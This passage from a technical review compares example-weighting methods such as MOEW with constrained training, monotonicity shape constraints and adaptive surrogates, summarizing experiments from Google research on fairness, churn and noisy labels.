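Zhai and colleagues prove this for linear models with more parameters than examples. Each training step changes the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs, so training can reach only points that differ from the starting point by such a sum. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one of these points fits all the labels, and training ends there whatever weights the examples have. They prove a similar result for very wide neural networks with squared loss.

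If MOEW trained such a model to the end, every α would produce nearly the same validation score, apart from random variation between runs. The Gaussian process would then be unable to identify better values of α, and the best of 200 weighted models would be no better than the best of 200 restarts.

A penalty on large parameters restores the effect of the example weights only if it is strong. Zhai and colleagues show that if the penalized model's training loss still falls below a small number ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most order √ε. In their example, a linear model trained on six images of digits, different weightings led to the same parameters with a penalty of 0.1 and to different parameters with a penalty of 10, but at 10 the models no longer fit the training data.

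*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) replicated Byrd and Lipton's result with cats and dogs on a small scale. It also tested models on points arranged in two interlocking half-moons. Logistic regression, whose straight boundary cannot separate the half-moons, still reflected the weights after 10,000 passes, but a small neural network that could separate them did not.

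Vo reports negligible gains in another test, in which the mix of cats and dogs within an "animal" class changed between training and testing. That test provides little evidence about weighting, because every model scored about 50.3% on a choice between two classes, which is hardly better than guessing.

### When weighting still helps

Early stopping preserves the effect of the weights and is common in practice. Byrd and Lipton point out that developers typically fine-tune the language model BERT for 3 or 4 passes through the data, while its predictions took over 100 passes to settle under the more extreme weights.

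*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* illustrates the early phase of training with four digits, two with 100 training examples each and two with only 10 each. With ordinary training, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only at step 183. With more weight on the rare digits, it had improved on all four by step 70.

Early stopping doesn't always solve the problem, though. Zhai and colleagues cite large studies of real applications in which weighting methods did not significantly beat ordinary training even with early stopping. According to *Contextures* (2025), one such study attributed earlier successes to poorly tuned baselines. That objection applies less to MOEW's experiments, because Zhao and colleagues tuned the models for uniform weighting.

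Importance weights can help even when a model has high capacity. In *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023) analysed kernel ridge regression, which can fit very flexible curves. They found that Shimodaira's condition also applies to this method: weights still help if the true relation is one the method can't represent, such as a sudden jump when all its curves are smooth. Most earlier studies that found weights unnecessary in flexible models had assumed that the model could represent the true relation.

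The type of shift also matters. In a simulation in *Importance Weighting Correction of Regularized Least-Squares for Target Shift* (2022), leaving out the weights increased the error when label frequencies changed, even for a model that could represent the true relation. When label frequencies change, the best prediction for a given input changes too. The first spam study, the one where importance weighting clearly helped, had this type of shift.

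Language models provide recent evidence that training weights can matter at a much larger scale. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on data with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics. Doubling the weight of the mathematics loss, without changing the data, raised the score on the mathematics test GSM8K from 27.67 to 38.59. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27.

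In a longer run on 240 billion tokens (pieces of text), a rule that set the weights automatically improved the GSM8K score by 17.06 points. Most of these results come from single runs, but gains this large are unlikely to be noise. Li and colleagues explain that a loss weight acts like a separate learning rate for each type of text. It probably also matters that a model of this size cannot predict 240 billion tokens perfectly, so some errors always remain to be traded off against each other. The number of parameters is therefore a less useful guide for MOEW than whether the model still makes errors on its training data when training stops.

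### The missing comparisons

Zhao and colleagues did not compare MOEW with training or fine-tuning a model on the validation set. Their concern about overfitting applies to models with many parameters, but most of theirs were small. Counting from the layer sizes, the web page network had 361 parameters for 10,000 validation examples, the spam network 481 for 10,000, the wine network 1,041 for 12,000, and the crime classifier 96 for 500. Only the digit networks had more parameters than validation examples. The web page validation set also contained the fine-grained ratings used in the metric, which the training set lacked.

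Fine-tuning gave mixed results when Hiranandani and colleagues tested it alongside their own method. On CIFAR-10 images with many wrong training labels, fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labelled images raised accuracy from 58.2% to 76.9%, while the gradient-based weights of Ren and colleagues reached 65.1%. But on the black-box fairness metric for census data, fine-tuning scored 0.738 and gradient-based weights 0.729, about the same as the 0.736 for plain training. All three scored well below simply tuning the decision threshold.

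Fine-tuning with the ordinary loss can make up for bad or outdated data, but it does not address a mismatch between the loss and the metric. It would probably have competed well with MOEW on web pages and less well on the spam metric. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) uses weighted data to correct an existing model and reports that this works better than retraining from scratch.

The MOEW experiments also omit gradient-learned weights, although Ren and colleagues had published their method the year before the ICML paper. That method could not have used the spam metric directly, but it could have used smooth versions of the worst-digit and worst-price goals. *Neural Architecture Search of Sample Reweighting Networks for Complex Distribution Shift* (2026) continues this line of research. It trains a network to assign the weights, using a small, clean set from the target distribution, and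 automatically searches for the network's best depth, width and input.

The fairness experiment lacks a comparison with constrained training, which limits the gap between groups during training. The gap in false positive rates has a known formula, so it does not require a black-box method. Zhao and colleagues cite several papers on constrained training, including work by Gupta and Narasimhan, but their fairness experiment compared the method only with uniform and importance weighting, with and without post-shift.

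## Weights, constraints and shape rules in Gupta's work on specifying goals

Maya Gupta had been working on constrained training, which MOEW's fairness experiment did not include as a comparison, since at least 2016. At Google she ran the GlassBox team, which, according to Sloan Film Summit, focused on controllable machine learning. Her group's methods differ in what a person has to supply. MOEW requires a score to maximize. A rate constraint requires a bound, such as at least 80% recall in India, and a shape constraint requires a rule about inputs, such as that a higher exam score never lowers an applicant's rating.

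Gupta discussed several of these controls at a Google symposium in September 2017. According to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Maya Gupta on controlling machine learning* (2017), which paraphrases most of the talk, she described training data as a model's role models and the best way to control it. She also said people can find it hard to state what they want. She was optimistic about machine learning but wanted "more work on the steering wheel", including controls that are easier to use.

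### Bounds on decision rates

Many practical goals concern how often a classifier makes a positive or negative decision on some set of examples. Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, turned such goals into bounds that training must respect. Let p⁺(D) and p⁻(D) be the shares of dataset D that the classifier labels positive and negative. A rate constraint has the form

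Σₖ [ αₖ p⁺(Dₖ) + βₖ p⁻(Dₖ) ] ≤ κ,

where a person chooses the datasets Dₖ, the coefficients αₖ and βₖ, and the bound κ. To require 80% recall in India, D is the set of truly positive Indian examples and the constraint is p⁻(D) ≤ 0.2. A fairness constraint might require the classifier to approve women at least 80% as often as men.

Churn, the share of decisions that change when a new classifier replaces an old one, also fits this form. Suppose the old classifier is right 70% of the time and the new one 75%. If they disagree on only 5% of examples and the new one is right each time, about a dozen labelled disagreements are enough to show that it is better. If they disagree on 55%, with the new one right on 30% and the old one on 25%, it takes closer to 1,000. Limiting churn therefore reduces the labelling needed to show an improvement, and measuring churn requires no labels.

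Goh and colleagues also considered examples that would be especially embarrassing to get wrong. Engineers often raise the weights of these examples by hand, but too much weight distorts decisions on similar examples and too little leaves the errors in place. The right weight also changes with new data and features. They proposed requiring the classifier to get a certain share of these examples right, but warned that this constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

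Their algorithm nevertheless works by weighting examples. An inner step trains a linear classifier on weighted data, and an outer step adjusts one number per constraint, called a Lagrange multiplier, which changes the weights. MOEW nests its steps the same way, but here the outer step is meant to satisfy bounds instead of raising a score.

In one experiment, they retrained a Google classifier that decides whether to show users an interface element. They used two labelled datasets, of 131,840 and 53,877 examples, and 68,892 unlabelled examples for measuring churn. The new classifier had to match the old one's recall and stay within a churn limit. At every limit they tried, it had lower churn and fewer errors than a classifier trained without constraints, whose threshold they set to reach the required recall. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) report in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable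 Constraints* that, in a separate experiment on fairness in census data, their method improved accuracy by up to 0.5% over an earlier one.

### Training as a game

The 2016 algorithm handled only linear classifiers and became slow with more than a handful of constraints. Cotter and colleagues extended the approach to neural networks. A rate is calculated by counting decisions, and a tiny change in the parameters usually changes none of them, so the rate's slope is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training.

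The usual remedy is to replace the count with a surrogate such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − f), where f is the model's score and a positive f means a positive decision. But a limit on the surrogate can be much stricter than the limit the person intended. Suppose that at most 20% of a dataset may receive negative decisions, and that of 100 examples, 82 score 0.2 and 18 score −0.1. The model meets this limit, since only 18% of its decisions are negative. But the average hinge loss is 0.82 × 0.8 + 0.18 × 1.1 = 0.854, far above the limit of 0.2. Training that relied on the surrogate alone would keep raising scores, possibly at the expense of accuracy.

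The solution in the 2018 paper, the proxy-Lagrangian, uses the surrogate only where training needs a slope. It sets up a game between two players, each of which is a procedure with its own formula:

- The model player adjusts the parameters θ to lower λ₁ · loss(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ₊₁ · surrogateᵢ(θ).
- The multiplier player adjusts the λ values, which are non-negative and sum to one, to raise Σᵢ λᵢ₊₁ · violationᵢ(θ).

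Here violationᵢ is the actual rate minus its bound. The multiplier player can use real counts because its updates don't use their gradient with respect to θ. If the model breaks a constraint, that constraint's multiplier grows and the model player gives it more weight. Once the counts satisfy every bound, the weight shifts back to the ordinary loss.

The players may never settle on one model, so the theoretical guarantee covers a randomized classifier, which picks one of several saved models at random for each decision. Cotter and colleagues prove that this classifier needs at most one more model than there are constraints. The guarantee also assumes a nearly perfect solver for the model player's problem, but gradient descent isn't one. In their experiments, the best single saved model was never strictly worse than the randomized classifier, so practitioners can usually avoid random decisions.

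One experiment used a Google classifier that discards irrelevant search results. The existing classifier had an error rate of 39.7%. Retraining without constraints cut this to 27.6%, but in the worst of ten regions the new classifier misclassified about 37% of the cases that the old one had got right. Cotter and colleagues then set a 5% limit on this share in every region. The best single model kept about two thirds of the improvement, with an error rate of 31.9%, but slightly exceeded the limit in the worst region, at 6.6%.

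The bound applies to the training data, and a model that meets it there can still exceed it on new data. On the Adult census data, the constraints reduced the largest training violation from 8.0 to 1.8 percentage points, but the test violation stayed at 5.6. One of the groups had only 345 positive training examples. Cotter and colleagues advise practitioners to expect such overfitting and leave some slack when setting the bounds.

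### Constraints, penalties and MOEW

Instead of using constraints, one could add a penalty to the training loss for each goal that the model misses. Cotter and colleagues object that someone must then choose a weight for every penalty, and that the weights can interact. Suppose a penalty on missed positives gives 80% recall in India. Adding another for Brazil may lower India's recall to 76%, so the first penalty needs adjusting again. A constraint requiring 80% recall in India means the same thing however many other constraints there are, and it is easy to check whether training met it.

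This is a good argument for bounds with a fixed meaning, but some constraints define the bound relative to the model's other results. Suppose a group's false positive rate may be at most 125% of the overall rate. If the group's rate is 12% and the overall rate is 8%, the limit is 10%. Training can satisfy the constraint by raising the overall rate to 10%, which moves the limit to 12.5% without lowering the rate for anyone.

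Zaldivar (2020) gives a similar warning in *Setting Fairness Goals with the TensorFlow Constrained Optimization Library*. The library, which Google released for developers, builds on this research. If one of four groups is much harder to classify, requiring equal accuracy may simply lower accuracy for the other three. Requiring at least 75% accuracy for each group is usually safer, if the model can reach it.

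Zaldivar also describes a classifier for toxic comments on Wiki discussion pages. Only 1.3% of the comments mentioned a term related to sexuality, and many of those were toxic, so the unconstrained model wrongly flagged many harmless ones. The developers constrained the false positive rates for four sensitive topics. They used a separate dataset with more examples of each topic for the constraints, and the original data only for the main loss. False positives fell considerably on all four topics, with almost no change in accuracy.

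MOEW avoids part of the objection to penalties because it finds the weights itself. It also handles goals that are not weighted sums of decision rates, because Zhao and colleagues need only a program that returns a score. Cotter and colleagues left constraints of that kind as an open question.

However, that score has to combine all the goals, so someone must still decide how much accuracy a point of recall in India is worth. MOEW also doesn't guarantee that the model will meet any single goal, because it maximizes only the combined score. A person could give a score of zero to every model with less than 80% recall in India. But then a model with 79% recall would score the same as one with 20%, and the search would still return a model if none of them reached 80%.

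MOEW's weights may also be too coarse for the goal. If each group has its own constraint, each constraint has its own multiplier, which can raise the weight of false positives in a group that has too many. MOEW can do this only if its embedding separates that group from the others. This may be one reason the false positive gap in the crime experiment was still 58% even when MOEW was used to minimize it.

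### A small expert dataset beside a large noisy one

Both approaches can use a small set of trustworthy labels to correct a model that learns mainly from a larger, noisier set. In her 2017 talk, Gupta illustrated this with 100 hand-labelled examples, too few to train on, which the system must classify with about 95% accuracy. Cotter and colleagues call these "steering examples".

They tested the idea on a Google classifier that decides how many business results to show for a query such as "coffee near me". They had 70,874 training examples with noisy labels and 1,814 steering examples, which experts had labelled more carefully. Training on the steering examples alone had earlier given a cross-validated error of 33%, and the goal was to match that error on these examples while doing as well as possible on the noisy data.

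| Training | Error on noisy test data | Error on steering examples |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy data only | 35.38% | 36.16% |
| Steering examples only | 39.30% | 28.44% |
| Noisy data with constraint | 35.15% | 32.86% |

The last row is the best single model from a simpler version of the game, which Cotter and colleagues recommend as an easy alternative. It got about 60 more steering examples right than the model trained on the noisy data alone, and did no worse on the noisy test data. The steering errors in the table appear to come from the same examples that the constraint used in training, so the gain on new expert-labelled examples may be smaller. The model trained only on those examples had such a gap, with an error of 28% in the table but 33% in cross-validation.

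MOEW would use the steering examples as the validation set and search for the training weights that give the best accuracy on them. The web page experiment was set up this way, with coarse labels for training and finer ratings for validation. Neither team tried the other's method on its own task, but the methods' assumptions suggest when each would work better.

MOEW assumes that the validation set resembles future data, but the expert-labeled steering examples do not, because they were deliberately concentrated on key types of problems. MOEW would keep optimizing accuracy on these unusual cases, even if accuracy on ordinary ones fell sharply, unless its score counted both. The constraint requires only 67% accuracy on the steering examples and leaves the rest of the training to the large dataset. But the constraint uses the expert labels to train every parameter of the network, which makes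 overfitting easier than in MOEW, where they only determine a few weight parameters.

A team with a representative sample of future cases therefore has a good reason to try MOEW. If it instead has a list of cases the model should not get wrong, a constraint is the more natural choice.

### Rules about inputs

Accuracy constraints can work alongside shape constraints. For a classifier that decides whether a query calls for a map, Cotter and colleagues required the new model to be at least as accurate as the old one in each of ten regions. They also imposed 148,800 small constraints so that its score would move in only one direction as each of 28 of its 32 inputs increased. Test error was 30.0% with the regional constraints and 31.0% without them, although the worst region still missed its target by 1.8 points.

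Gupta used the example of coffee shops to explain the purpose of such shape constraints. A flexible curve relating customers' happiness to a shop's distance may fit nearby shops well but turn upward at long distances, where there is little data. A system using this curve may work in Tokyo but send people in Montana many miles away for coffee. A monotonicity constraint, the most common shape constraint, prevents this by requiring that greater distance never raise the score when all other inputs stay the same.

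*Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints* (Wang and Gupta, 2020) applies shape rules to ethics. The rules limit how a model may treat an individual. For example, it must not penalize someone for a better qualification. Most research on fair machine learning instead compares average results across groups.

In their law school example, the models predict whether a student will pass the bar exam from undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and score on the LSAT, the law school admission test. With the LSAT score fixed at 15 on the dataset's scale, an ordinary neural network rated a student with a GPA of 2.7 as more likely to pass than one with 3.5. The network was trained on 19,064 students, but few of them were in some parts of the input range.

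Wang and Gupta used a simpler model that adds one curve for GPA to another for the LSAT. Each curve consists of 20 adjustable values connected by straight lines, so it cannot fall if each value is required to be at least as high as the one before. Test accuracy was 94.97% with both constraints and 94.89% without them. Removing the unfair penalties therefore barely changed accuracy here, and the difference, about four of the roughly 5,400 test students, is too small to show that the constraints improve it.

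The guarantee holds for every possible applicant, including those unlike anyone in the training data. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (2020) points out that developers can promise this behaviour before they train the model. MOEW could include violations of such a rule in its score, but reweighting the examples could only make violations less common and could not rule them out where there is no data.

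Equal group averages do not guarantee that the individual rule holds. Suppose two states have equal numbers of rich and poor schools. One state funds 60% of its rich schools and 40% of its poor ones, and the other does the reverse. Overall, half the schools in each group are funded, but in the first state, being poor reduces a school's chance of funding.

The individual rule also does not guarantee equal averages. Suppose state A funds 80% of poor schools and 70% of rich ones, while state B funds 30% and 20%. Poor schools have the advantage in both states, but if 90% of rich schools are in A and 90% of poor schools are in B, the overall rates are 65% for rich schools and 35% for poor ones. Wang and Gupta prove that the rule limits the disparity, but the limit is loose when the groups' other characteristics differ greatly. In this example, rich schools could be funded at up to nine times the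 rate of poor schools without exceeding the limit.

The loss of accuracy was not always negligible. When they required a credit model with 24 inputs never to penalize earlier payment, test accuracy fell from 82.02% to 80.86%. They attribute this to the random sample, which may be right, since training accuracy hardly changed. But the constrained model misclassified about 70 more of the 6,000 test customers, which is a large difference between two models presumably scored on the same people. They also note that the rules do not apply directly to photos or addresses, which have no natural order, and that other inputs may carry the same sensitive information.

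### Learning how a metric depends on a few losses

Gupta's group also developed a method between MOEW and constraints. In adaptive surrogates, a person supplies both a black-box metric and a few training losses that are likely to affect it. Jiang, Adigun and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates*, write the metric, here an error to minimize, as

M(θ) = ψ(ℓ₁(θ), …, ℓ_K(θ)) + ε(θ),

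where the ℓₖ are the chosen losses, ψ is an unknown function that never falls when a loss rises, and ε is what the losses cannot explain.

The method makes small random changes to the model and measures how the losses and the metric respond. Suppose raising the loss on positive examples by 0.1 increases the metric by 0.03, while the same rise on negative examples increases it by 0.01. The positive loss then affects the metric three times as much at that point. The algorithm uses this estimate to set new targets for the losses, adjusts the model toward them, and repeats.

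If each loss is an average over one group or label, this amounts to learning one weight per group or label. MOEW can also vary the weights within a group, but it has to retrain the model for every weighting it tries. Adaptive surrogates measure the metric many more times, with 1,000 random changes in each of 250 rounds, but each measurement only requires evaluating a slightly changed model.

In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested the method on the F-measure averaged over two groups. With clean data, it did about as well as methods that use the metric's formula. They then added noise to the features of one group in the training data but left a small validation set clean. Their method gave the best F-measure at most noise levels on the four datasets, probably because it could use the clean data to adjust how much each group's losses counted.

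In another test, the training labels were only stand-ins for the true labels. The task was to predict whether two business descriptions referred to the same business, but the model was trained on whether they had the same phone number. Plain logistic regression had an error of 34.0%. Post-shift, which here tuned a single threshold on correctly labelled validation data, reduced it to 25.1%. Adaptive surrogates had an error of 25.6% with hinge losses and 23.6% with sigmoid losses. Sigmoid losses follow the actual error count more closely, but the paper's convergence theory doesn't cover them. On census data, with being recorded as a wife used as a stand-in for being female, post-shift had an error of 32.2% and adaptive surrogates had 31.4% with either loss.

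Jiang and colleagues conclude that post-shift "should be a required baseline" for research on custom metrics. Post-shift adjusts only one number, but it can do so using the true metric. For many metrics, it is also the best possible method if the model's probabilities are correct. This recommendation applies less to MOEW's spam and web page experiments, because Zhao and colleagues fixed the share of examples that the classifier selected, which already determined the threshold.
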